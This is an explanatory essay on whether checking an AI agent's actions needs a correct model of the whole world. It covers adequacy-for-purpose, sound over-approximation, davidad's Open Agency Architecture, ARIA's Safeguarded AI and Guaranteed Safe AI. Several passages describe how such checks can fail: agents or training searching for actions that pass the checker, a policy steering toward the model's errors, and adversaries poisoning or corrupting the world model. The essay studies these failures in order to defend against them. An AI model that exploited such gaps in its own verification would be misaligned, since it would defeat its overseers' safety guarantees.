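# Does checking every action an AI agent could take require a correct model of the whole world?

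## Models judged by their purpose, and agents that may do anything

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how an agent's actions change the world. An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as running programs, sending messages or steering a machine, as well as answering questions. Before an action takes effect, a separate program uses the model to predict its results and allows it only if they are acceptable. A mistake in the model can let a harmful action through, so it matters how much of the world the model has to get right.

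A model has to be good enough for the job its users have for it. This standard works well for a flood forecast, but it is hard to apply to an agent that might do almost anything. A model good enough to predict the result of anything the agent might do would seem to have to be right about everything, and nobody has such a model or expects to get one. Perhaps the model needs to predict only whether an action would break one of a few safety rules, rather than everything the action would do.

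### Good enough for what

Adequacy-for-purpose is the view that people should judge a model by whether it serves a stated purpose, not by how completely it matches the part of the world it is about. Scientists and philosophers had endorsed this view for years but said little about what it meant, so the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) set out to explain it in *Model Evaluation*. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false in places, because they simplified it on purpose, so it makes more sense to test whether the model will do a particular job than whether it is true. A good match with past observations can also lead people to trust the model on other matters, where the simplifications do harm.

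A street map leaves out trees, sewers and the heights of buildings, and it draws the main roads much wider than they are. None of this matters to a driver who wants to find the hospital, but the exaggerated widths would matter a lot to a lorry driver who wanted to know whether the lorry fits between two houses.

For Parker, a purpose is a goal. A model is adequate for that goal in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the goal, even if it would often fail on similar occasions. It is adequate in a type of use if using it on occasions of that type is very likely to achieve the goal. One of her examples is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, used to predict whether the water at certain points on the US coast will exceed preset danger levels in the next 48 hours. Its yes-or-no predictions must nearly always be right when the usual forecasters use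 it in their usual way under normal conditions, but the model need not give the height of the water to the centimetre.

Whether a model is adequate depends partly on the forecasters and their routine. The model must fit the target, the user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal together. For example, a street map can be good enough for planning a route at home but useless to the same person at a junction in the dark.

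Adequacy is therefore different from accuracy, and harder to assess. An evaluator can assess a model's accuracy by comparing each part with the world. That often fails for adequacy, because errors in different parts can cancel out, or a later step can correct them, as when weather services adjust a model's output for its known biases. So a large error in one part need not make the whole model inadequate, and good performance in one setting may be weak evidence of adequacy in another, where the users or the method differ.

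A more detailed model can even be worse for its purpose. Parker gives the example of equations so accurate and complex that people looking for an explanation cannot find it in them. She also discusses a study of water policy in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, whose modellers had to try out many policies within a five-year programme. A more detailed model that took too long to run would not have served that purpose. Sophistication does not guarantee adequacy either. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, reports that many of the newest climate models had excellent pedigrees and detailed physics, yet their estimates of the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases fell outside a range that had been stable for decades. Climate scientists then gave some of these models less weight, or none, when they estimated future warming, but not when they estimated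 some other variables.

Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also titled *Model Evaluation*, lists other standards, including accurate and comprehensive representation and relevant similarity to the target, and points out that the choice of standard changes what an evaluator has to examine. But the difficulty with open-ended agents can already be seen in the 2020 account. Parker grants there that high-fidelity models are desirable for many purposes, and she observes that modellers' actual purposes are often "rather circumscribed and local". The definition of adequacy doesn't limit how wide a purpose can be, though, and the wider it is, the less an adequate model can leave out.

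### Checking an action against a model

In *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a lecture at the University of Illinois, Mitra (2026) uses automatic emergency braking to show how engineers check a machine against a model. The model tracks a car's position, its speed and the position of the car ahead, and a rule computes their next values from their present ones. The car's policy, meaning the rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state, is to brake when the gap shrinks to the sensing distance. The engineers also need a safety predicate, a yes-or-no condition on states or histories of the world that determines whether the system has violated a safety requirement. Here the condition is that the gap has closed to zero.

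To prove the car safe, engineers have to show that no state it can reach satisfies the condition. If there are only a few states, a computer can follow every possible run to its end. But a car has too many possible positions and speeds for that, and computing exactly which of them can occur may be infeasible. So engineers compute a larger set that is certain to contain every state the car can reach. This is a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can happen and possibly more. If it rules out a crash, then no crash can happen.

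In Mitra's proof, a car at speed *v* that slows at a rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. It never goes faster than *v* in that time, so it cannot travel farther than *v*²/*a*. If it starts to brake when the gap is larger than that, it does not hit the car ahead. The proof assumes only that the car ahead does not roll backwards, so it does not depend on where that driver is going or why.

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that take off 5 metres per second every second, the shortcut *v*²/*a* gives 80 metres. A real car slows down throughout braking and stops in about 40. So if the car starts to brake 60 metres behind a stationary one, it is safe, but the proof cannot show it. This is a false alarm, a safe action that cannot be shown to be safe using the model. If ice on the road reduces the braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 100 metres to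 stop. The model is still based on good brakes, so a start at 90 metres passes the check and the car crashes. This is a missed violation, an action that passes as safe under the model but violates a safety predicate.

The proof was valid in both cases, but on the ice the model did not match the road. Mitra lists friction among the things the simple model leaves out, along with sensing errors, the other driver's behaviour and the timing of the car's own computer. One repair is nondeterminism, which means specifying a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring safety under all of them. In one version of the braking model, the strength of the brakes is a range instead of a single number. If the engineers widen the range to include ice, the model covers the crash, but safety then requires a gap of 200 metres at all times, which most drivers would find impractical.

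The checking method, like the model, can leave out cases. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, a tutorial from the École normale supérieure in Paris, warns that some methods follow only the first part of each possible run and so can miss later errors. Methods that include runs that could never occur can instead raise false alarms. A false alarm blocks a useful action, whereas a missed violation loses whatever the predicate was meant to protect. Avoiding every missed violation is easy with a model in which anything might follow from anything, but such a model never clears an action that could matter, so the difficulty is in staying sound while still letting the agent do some work.

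Emergency braking is also easier to check because the engineers know the policy. They do not know an open-ended agent's policy, or at least not in a form they can analyse, so the check has to cover every reachable action, meaning any action or sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in its actual situation. For the car, the reachable actions are braking and not braking, but an agent with an internet connection, a bank account and the ability to write programs can do an enormous number of things, most of which nobody has ever tried.

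That last point limits how far anyone can test such a model. The most direct test of adequacy is to use the model for its purpose and see whether it succeeds, but, as Parker notes, nobody wants to wait for a nuclear reactor breach to find out whether a dispersal model works. Evaluators instead use similar cases, and then have to argue that the cases are similar enough. Accurate ordinary predictions are also weak evidence of adequacy. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) warns that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without being able to tell what happens when visibility itself deteriorates. Zou is writing about world models that AI systems use for their own planning, but the warning also applies to a model that checks an agent from outside. An agent's actions deliberately change conditions in the world, so a model that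 has learned only correlations may fail to predict the effects of those actions, which a checker needs to know.

### The collapse argument

Suppose, then, that the model's job is to cover everything the agent could do. The collapse argument runs as follows.

1. The purpose of the model is to predict the consequences of any reachable action.
2. For every feature of the world, some reachable action has consequences that depend on it.
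3. An adequate model gets all these consequences right.
4. So an adequate model gets every feature of the world right.

The conclusion is that the model must be globally correct, meaning right about every feature of the world and every transition between its states. If the argument works, adequacy-for-purpose is no easier to meet than perfect representation once the agent is open-ended enough, because the agent's purpose no longer justifies leaving anything out.

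Step 2 is fairly easy to support. An agent that can look things up, or pay someone to measure them, can make the outcome of its action depend on almost any feature of the world. If it bets on the depth of a lake, for example, the depth determines who gets the money, and a model that has the depth wrong may get the outcome wrong. The agent can't do this with some features, such as the composition of a star too far away for anyone to observe. So "every feature" should probably read "every feature that the agent can make some outcome depend on". This is a real restriction, but it would not make the model much easier to build.

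A model can get a single prediction right while being wrong about the features involved, because its errors can cancel. If a model has the lake five metres too deep and the anchor rope five metres too long, it will still be right about whether the anchor reaches the bottom. But the agent can also measure the rope, and the model will predict the wrong length. The more actions the purpose covers, the more likely it is that one of them will expose one error without the other. When the purpose covers all reachable actions, a defender of adequacy can place little reliance on errors cancelling.

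The same defender might say that adequacy in a type of use only requires success to be very likely. That is good enough for storm surge, because where a hurricane lands does not depend on where the forecast is weakest. But an agent may keep proposing actions until one gets past the checker. If the model wrongly passes one action in a million, an agent that searches widely for an action that passes and also scores well on its own goal may find such an error, even if the agent is not hostile. Step 1 therefore refers to any reachable action, not just typical ones.

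### The narrowing reply

The narrowing reply is an objection to the word "consequences" in steps 1 and 3. To check an action for safety, people need to know only whether it would violate a safety predicate, not everything that would follow from it. For example, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a world model to cover only the effects relevant to the safety specification.

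With that change, the purpose in step 1 becomes to predict, for any reachable action, whether it violates one of the predicates. Step 3 becomes weaker in two ways. An adequate model now has to be right only about the predicates, and it may raise false alarms as long as it misses no violations and the agent can still do something useful. Step 2 can still be true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. The argument would need a new premise, that for every feature of the world there is a reachable action whose *safety* depends on it. The bet on the lake does not support that premise, because if the predicate is about collisions between aircraft, who wins the bet does not affect whether an action is safe.

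An inaccurate model is often good enough to answer a narrow question. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, describe a meteorologist whose rain gauge shows 35 millimetres. She knows the figure is too low because wind has blown some of the rain past the gauge, so she can safely conclude that more than 10 millimetres fell. A sound over-approximation also depends on knowing the direction of the error.

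There is also a precedent for changing the purpose when the original one is out of reach. Joel Katzav, another philosopher, had doubted that adequacy-for-purpose was much use in climate modelling, because it is often unclear whether a model can predict long-term change within stated margins. He proposed asking instead whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that nobody has good reason to exclude them. Parker answers that this is still adequacy-for-purpose, with an easier purpose, and she recommends the move in general, provided the easier purpose is also of interest. That proviso is important for safety, because someone can always find a predicate narrow enough for an existing model to handle, but it may not cover what people were worried about.

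A model's purpose determines both which actions it covers and which questions people ask about them. A driver's street map covers only driving along roads and answers one question, whether the route reaches the destination. A gas company's map of its pipes has to cover every spot in the city where somebody might dig, but it also answers only one question, whether the spade will hit a pipe. The map can leave out street names and show each pipe as a band two metres wide, though the wide bands will cause some false alarms. It has to include every pipe, because digging into an unrecorded one would be a missed violation.

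The collapse argument covers all actions and all questions. The narrowing reply keeps all the actions but limits the questions. Limiting the actions instead, for example by removing the agent's internet connection, would weaken step 2 directly, but the agent would no longer be the open-ended one that caused the problem. The pipe map suggests that even with narrower questions, covering every action still requires complete information about one kind of thing, and how demanding that is depends on the question. To show whether digging at a given spot could lead to anyone being harmed, the map would need to include foundations, soil, power cables, traffic and perhaps the health of the neighbours.

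### When the makers do not know the purpose

All of this assumes that whoever evaluates the model knows what it is for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, challenges Bokulich and Parker's view that people should judge data models (data after processing, such as rainfall readings corrected for wind) by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis argues that this can be a poor way to evaluate data models when the people who generate the data are separated from the people who use them. The example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data on communities of microbes.

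People building a world model for checking actions will often be better placed than people building a data model, because they can write down the safety predicates before they start and so know the questions the model must answer. They don't know which actions the agent will propose, but they don't have to guess if the model covers all reachable actions. Wallis's challenge has little force in this case. It has much more if one organisation builds a general-purpose world model and others bring their own agents and predicates to it. The builders then know neither the actions nor the questions, so they will naturally try to make the model as accurate as they can about as much as they can, which is the standard that adequacy-for-purpose was meant to replace.

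Bokulich and Parker do allow for uses that the original collector never foresaw. On their account, data can be adequate given the resources of a later user, who may know a correction that the collector did not. If the same applied to world models, whoever writes the predicates would have to assess whether the model is adequate. They would need to know where the builders simplified and the direction of the resulting errors, because without the direction they cannot tell a false alarm from a missed violation.

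## A simulation of the world: the Open Agency Architecture and the programme that followed

The Open Agency Architecture is probably the closest anyone has come to proposing a general-purpose model of the whole world for checking an AI. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, published an early draft of it in 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Kolly and Segerie wrote a longer explanation in 2023, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread it.

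The aim was to build an AI system powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", roughly the years when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. People would use other AI systems to help write a formal model of the world. They would train the powerful system inside the model and release it only if a computer could prove that it met certain safety conditions there.

### How the plan was meant to work

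The model would have many layers, from quantum chemistry, which describes how atoms bond and react, up to everyday objects, people and institutions. Kolly and Segerie compare it to a combination of Google Earth, the video game Grand Theft Auto IV and the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. AI systems would search about 2 million scientific papers for what belongs in the model, and people would check the model line by line.

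Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so the plan uses a large set of models instead of one. Suppose one model puts the chance of a dam overflowing at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and nobody can tell which is nearer the truth. If the safety condition allows at most 3 per cent, the AI's proposal for the dam fails, because it has to meet the condition under the worst model in the set. This approach, called credal sets, combines ordinary probability with nondeterminism. No single model has to be correct, as long as something in the set is close enough to reality. But Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the approach only helps with uncertainties that people know about and can't put a number on, not with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

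The AI would learn a policy by trial and error inside the model. A model checker, a program that proves statements about every possible run, would then have to establish limits on how badly the policy could do on each safety condition. This is in one way easier than checking an unknown agent from outside, because the proof has to cover only what this policy would do. But training is a wide search for a policy that scores well, so it may find errors in the model just as a searching agent would. A commenter on the 2022 post similarly wrote that whatever finds the policy is "putting adversarial pressure" on the theorem. The collapse argument therefore still applies, even though the checker knows the policy.

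### Enough science and enough ethics

One of the plan's main assumptions, which Dalrymple calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people can build a model that captures "enough critical dynamics accurately enough" to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can understand it as well as scientists understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must be efficient enough for an AI to train on it.

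The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions) is about the safety conditions. It holds that people can list measurable features of the future such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero, and that keeping them there is feasible. Possible conditions include not raising anyone's chance of dying and not physically hurting people. Kolly and Segerie call these preferences coarse because they are meant to prevent a catastrophe and leave most ethical questions open. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution, but Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on them for decades could be risky.

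The first hypothesis is that a model of the world can be good enough for its purpose. Dalrymple had once argued that nobody can use a formal model to prove anything about effects in the real world, because a model is not the world itself. By the time of the 2022 post, Dalrymple thought it plausible that people could make good enough models. The plan also involved discarding anything an AI had learned about the world that people could not understand, which suggests that the goal was not a complete model.

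The AI still had to achieve something enormous as well as avoid harm, so the model had to show that the AI's plans would work. A sound over-approximation is much less useful for that. A model that lets the car ahead stop at any moment can still show that the car behind will not hit it if it brakes, but it can't show that the car behind will arrive on time.

### An accelerator and a loudspeaker

Kolly and Segerie give two examples of things the model could leave out. The first is advanced physics. A model that starts at quantum chemistry could not predict the results of some experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. But the check would block any plan that risked interfering with those experiments, so it doesn't require a complete theory of physics.

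For this to work, the model has to include the risk. An agent might interfere with an experiment at CERN by breaking into the control computers, selling CERN a faulty part or persuading an employee to change a setting. If the model leaves out one of these routes, a plan that uses it will pass the check. So the model doesn't need a theory of what happens inside the accelerator, but it has to include every way of interfering from outside. It also has to cover any other machine that could produce the same effects, including one that the agent builds itself. A limit on particle energy might deal with all such machines, but it would also block some harmless experiments. A rule against affecting CERN in any way would block almost everything, since any large project slightly changes the price of the electricity that CERN buys.

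Unknown physics could still matter if the agent worked it out for itself. Dalrymple's intuition was that this would rarely happen, because existing data mostly don't settle the open questions of physics. An agent would then need new experiments before it could use the unknown physics, and the check could block those experiments. If the intuition is right, the model can safely be wrong about a good deal of physics.

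The second example comes from Dalrymple. You can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you know very little about music. Suppose that a loudspeaker can produce at most 90 decibels at a distance of one metre. In the open air the level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is 84 at two metres and 78 at four. If nobody can come closer than four metres, the sound that reaches them will stay below 80 decibels whatever music the loudspeaker plays. The proof doesn't require any knowledge of melody or rhythm.

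The model does need to include every loudspeaker. A second one of the same kind beside the first can add up to 6 decibels, which brings the level at four metres to 84, so a model without it would miss a violation. An agent with an internet connection could also set off a fire alarm, order fireworks or invite a crowd to cheer under someone's window, so the model would have to include alarms, fireworks and how people respond to invitations. Like the gas company's map, the model must be complete about one kind of thing, in this case anything that can make a loud noise near somebody's ears.

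The limit also has to be the right condition. Some antibiotics damage hearing, so an agent that could change people's prescriptions could deafen them without making any sound. Someone would have to add a condition about drugs, and the model would then need some pharmacology. The two sufficiency hypotheses are therefore in tension, because each condition people add to make the list sufficient for safety gives the model more to predict, which makes it harder for the science to be sufficient.

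### How much of the world is left

Even without particle physics, the model has a lot to cover. Kolly and Segerie point out that simulating a whole room molecule by molecule is not feasible. The air in a living room alone contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules. The model would need a separate theory for each scale and would use the finer ones only where they matter. For example, if a robot in a room is doing a chemistry experiment, the model needs chemistry to predict whether anything will explode. Otherwise it can usually leave out the microscopic level.

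With an open-ended agent, someone first has to establish that its actions won't amount to a chemistry experiment. A robot cleaning a bathroom produces chlorine gas if it mixes bleach with an acidic descaler. The model could treat every mixture of unfamiliar substances as dangerous, which would be sound and require very little chemistry, but would stop the robot from doing some of its work.

Kolly and Segerie also say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the simulation would have to include. Dalrymple hoped to keep the safety conditions simple by defining harm as crossing a boundary, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. With such conditions, the AI probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer, which develops inside the boundary, but it could protect them from violence and pandemics. The model could then leave out a lot of medicine,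 but it would still have to include a lot of society, because a pandemic spreads through travel, work and family life, and people change their behaviour when they hear about it.

Dalrymple agreed that the model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy, especially given the limits on computing power. The commenter also doubted that anyone could prove the relevant properties, or that governments and companies would accept the cost. As a test case, the commenter described a highly efficient factory for making robots, designed by a superhuman AI, and thought it implausible that anyone could build and run it and prove it safe in this way. The commenter considered this about the least the plan would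 have to achieve for the AI to be useful.

The factory is a harder case than the loudspeaker because its products leave the building. A proof that the production line injures nobody might resemble the braking proof, showing that people are kept far enough from the moving machines. But the safety of the robots it makes depends on where they go, what software they run and who gives them orders, so the model would have to cover the homes and workplaces where they are used. The engineers could narrow the condition to injuries inside the factory, but then the proof would not cover the robots after they leave.

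This objection differs from the collapse argument. A model could leave out most of the world and still be too large to build or too slow to check, and the commenter doesn't claim that it has to be right about everything. Small prototypes would be one way to find out whether such a model is practical, and the commenter wanted them early, expecting them to fail. Kolly and Segerie had suggested one, a toy version of the video game Super Mario that uses the plan's approach to uncertainty. In a review written about two years later, one of the two regretted that nobody seemed to have built it. The lack of prototypes had become that reviewer's main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" plans to policymakers.

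Dalrymple expected that if any of the hypotheses were false, people would notice before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the model costs too much or no policy passes the check. It is less convincing if the model is missing something, because the proof still succeeds, as it did for the car on the ice. The plan included AI services that would look for events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. These could expose many errors, but they could not find a possibility that the model leaves out.

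### From the world to chosen domains

Dalrymple developed the idea further at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the thesis for a programme now backed by £59 million. Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post saying that the new thesis had made it largely outdated. Dalrymple was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024.

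The thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that has to "fully understand" how an agent affects the real world and keep the agent within agreed limits. The mathematical model behind the gatekeeper has to describe only the "task-relevant aspects of the real world", although the requirement to "fully understand" the agent's effects sounds a lot like the first step of the collapse argument. The programme had to demonstrate the method in only one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

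Dalrymple also listed criteria for choosing a domain for an early demonstration. Scientists should already understand the domain reasonably well and be able to measure it in enough detail, and it should not be too sensitive to its starting conditions to predict. Ideally, it should be difficult mainly because it has many parts. These criteria exclude much of what made the original model so daunting. They also tend to limit what the agent can do, since a power grid controller may be able to adjust generators but does not need to send email. ARIA was therefore narrowing the actions as well as the questions, so a successful demonstration would provide less evidence about open-ended agents.

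Even a narrow domain can depend on events outside it. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. He wanted a common mathematical language in which people could connect models from different fields. But a grid model doesn't have to predict lockdowns. It can allow for any demand within a wide range, and the controller then has to cope with all of it. If the range is wide enough, the model stays sound, but the grid has to keep more spare capacity than it usually needs.

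The thesis also includes precautions in case the model is wrong. A monitor would compare incoming data with the model and flag differences that might affect safety. A more cautious backup policy would be available for when the check on the main policy fails. How much the monitor helps depends on how quickly things go wrong. It could detect a slow change in electricity demand in plenty of time, but a driver who learns from the monitor that the road is icy may already be too close to the car ahead.

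Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade scientists, companies and governments around the world that it was feasible to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. This restriction could last until people had good enough defences against dangerous AI, which he wanted to achieve in less than 15 years.

### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of the programme. The work would have included training AI systems to write world models, find safety proofs and produce policies that pass the check. In November 2025 the agency announced that it had cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable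 than expected, so many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay for would probably arrive soon anyway. The agency decided to spend more on the mathematical tools that such models could use.

ARIA then changed its plans for applications. ARIA (2024) had offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to prepare uses of the gatekeeper in safety-critical areas, with a second round of £8.4 million to follow. The agency dropped the second round and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* overview page, ARIA explains that the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim had rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the rapid progress of AI had proved false. Projects from the first round continued. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in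 pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and countries had become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers. The programme would therefore concentrate on better tools and on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

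Neither reason concerns whether people can build good enough world models, so the change is not evidence that they can't. ARIA still funds research on the underlying theory, and its *Funded projects* page describes the goal as being able to "formally model and soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and epidemics among the possible applications. But the programme ends in late 2027, and the change makes it less likely to produce the evidence that would best support the approach, an AI system that controls something important in the physical world with a proof that it is safe.

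Ammann is also more cautious about some kinds of model. In fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, where the causes are uncertain, the new thesis suggests that people may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct. Checking consistency would help scientists find contradictions in a complicated model, but it would be much less useful for checking an agent's actions, because a consistent model can still be wrong about what the actions will do.

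By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In November the agency was still inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, under a call that ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists at £20 million. Teams have to build software and prove its main security properties under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. These assumptions replace much of the world model, and they can fail if an attacker uses an unknown flaw. A separate team will therefore try to break into each system after its builders have verified it.

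## The dispute over what a Guaranteed Safe AI world model must predict

Other researchers besides Dalrymple wanted to check an AI against a model of the world. In 2024, he and 16 co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described what their plans had in common and called this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. They defined the parts that any such system needs, but they did not insist on one enormous simulation and left open how much of the world the model has to cover. Critics have argued with them about the model's scope ever since.

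### What the definition requires

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes which of the AI's effects are acceptable, either as a yes-or-no predicate or as a limit on the probability of a violation. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

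Under the definition, the model should also include "all potential future effects" of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them if feasible. How demanding this is depends almost entirely on which effects count as relevant. For an agent that books lorries for a warehouse, a spending limit requires a model of prices and not much else, while a specification that nobody dies in a road accident requires a model of roads, weather and how long the drivers have been awake.

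"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that the model need not be "complete", and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the AI. This is an adequacy-for-purpose standard, though the paper doesn't use that term. A footnote adds that the model need not predict arbitrary properties of the world, and that its predictions need not be precise.

An appendix gives the mathematical version. A world model is a function

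*m*: *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

where *S* is the set of world states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of things the AI can observe. Δ(*O* × *S*) contains every probability distribution over the next observation and the next state, and the 𝒫 means that the model returns a set of them, as in Dalrymple's earlier plan. So the model has to give some answer for every action in every state, which is the coverage that the collapse argument starts from. But the answer can be vague. If the agent sends a lorry to Leeds, the model may return every distribution in which the lorry arrives between two and nine hours later.

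The builders also choose *S* and *A*. A state might contain only the position and weight of each lorry, and the model would still satisfy the formula. It would also satisfy the formula if the builders had chosen badly. If *A* contains only bookings, but the real agent can also write to the drivers and persuade them to skip their breaks, the model covers every action in *A* but leaves out a dangerous one. A commenter on the forum post by Dalrymple and colleagues called the paper, "uncharitably", a reformulation of the problem. That seems a fair description of the coverage condition, which states what a good model would achieve but not how to find all the relevant effects.

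The paper's example world models vary widely in scope. For an AI that translates programs from one programming language to another, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, it is a model of the human body and the environmental causes of disease.

### Levels 0 to 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

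| Level | World model | What it might be for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI | A driving system trained on recorded journeys |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next few seconds of video |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by humans | A program that proposes many models of braking, including the textbook one |
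| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Braking models that engineers have read and approved |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A braking model with a proof that it allows every motion that mechanics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never applies the brakes and the accelerator together |

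The top level of the ranking, Level 5, uses no world model, so a higher level does not mean a more complete model. A Level 5 guarantee requires no knowledge of the world because it would hold in any world, but it can cover only what the AI does, not what happens as a result. For example, a car controller that never applies the accelerator and brake at the same time can still hit a wall. The paper makes the general point that without a world model, a verifier can check how outputs relate to inputs but not how they relate to outcomes.

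Level 4 comes closest to global correctness. Physics is unfinished, but according to the paper, the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains, so the specification could require the AI to keep the system within those domains. The paper also acknowledges that perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on what human cells are like, and nobody can deduce that from physical laws alone. A model could predict every transition between states correctly and still be useless because its builders did not know which state the world was in.

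One system can combine a rigorous model of a machine with a looser model of the people around it. The authors suggest modelling people nondeterministically, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. For example, the car's model could let a pedestrian move in any direction, up to some top speed, without explaining why.

Learned simulators have another problem that has little to do with accuracy. An article from the University of York (2026) points out that safety constraints, limits on uncertainty and operating assumptions often remain outside learned world models. A simulator may predict video very well yet have no variable that represents a collision. The narrowing reply depends on asking the model a narrow question, so someone must first find a way to put that question to such a simulator.

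### An allowance for error

The model can also be wrong some of the time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the verifier has proved a policy safe for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The chance that the model is right at every step is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model is right, so the policy is safe for all *n* steps with at least that probability.

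A power grid controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day. If its model is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of a safe day is 98.6 per cent. Over a year, which has 525,600 steps, the guarantee falls to about half of 1 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent for a year, the model could be wrong only about once in 52 million steps. The real chance of a safe year may be much higher than the guarantee, because most errors in the model would probably do no harm, while the calculation counts every error as a failure.

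The paper also suggests running an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. Shorter runs make each proof easier, but they don't by themselves improve the odds over a year, because 365 daily guarantees of 98.6 per cent multiply to the same half of 1 per cent. To improve the odds, people would have to use the renewals to find and correct errors in the model.

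A sound over-approximation makes ε smaller, because the guarantee depends on how often something happens that the model rules out. A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand to the megawatt is wrong almost every day, but one that predicts a wide range is wrong only when demand falls outside it. A very inexact model can therefore have a very small ε.

The difficulty is that ε has to hold for the steps the AI actually takes. Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, gives an example from chess. Developers could train a network to model the rules, estimate the fraction of positions and moves on which it is wrong, and then verify that a chess AI cannot lose within a certain number of moves. The rules are much easier to learn than good play, and the proof covers every legal reply without predicting which one the opponent will choose. But Skalse acknowledges that the chess AI might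 target the model's errors. If so, the model may be wrong about only a tiny fraction of all positions but a large fraction of those the AI steers towards.

Attackers can also raise the error rate, so a rate measured before an attack does not show what the rate will be during one. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) recommends treating a system's learned world model as an attack surface, because an adversary may poison the training data, manipulate the sensors or corrupt the simulation used for certification.

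Some critics believe the world is too complex for anyone to build an accurate enough model. One of the paper's replies is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, accurate enough models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI needs only one plan that works, whereas the checker has to be right about every plan the AI might propose.

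They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good answer to someone who prefers a different approach, but it doesn't show that Guaranteed Safe AI will work.

### The mediation objection

A critic commenting on the forum post by Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that building a readable world model "as smart as our AI" would very likely be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse replied that the model only has to be good at predicting the variables that matter for the specification, "within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce", and doesn't have to predict as well as the AI.

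This version of the narrowing reply also restricts what the agent can do. If the warehouse agent can only make bookings, the model has to cover bookings, not everything a person with a telephone could do. The restriction doesn't help when an agent's outputs are open-ended, and the reply then depends on the specification alone.

The critic then asked whether predicting the safety variables would "contain all of the difficulty of predicting the world", since arbitrary intermediate variables could mediate them. A variable mediates an effect if the action changes it and it then changes the outcome. For instance, a late booking means a driver gets less sleep, and a tired driver is more likely to crash. The driver's sleep also depends on things like noise from the neighbours, a baby at home or a football match, so the model seems to need those as well. The critic compared predicting only the safety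 variables to predicting the next piece of text in scientific papers entirely in lower case, which is hardly any easier than predicting it with capitals.

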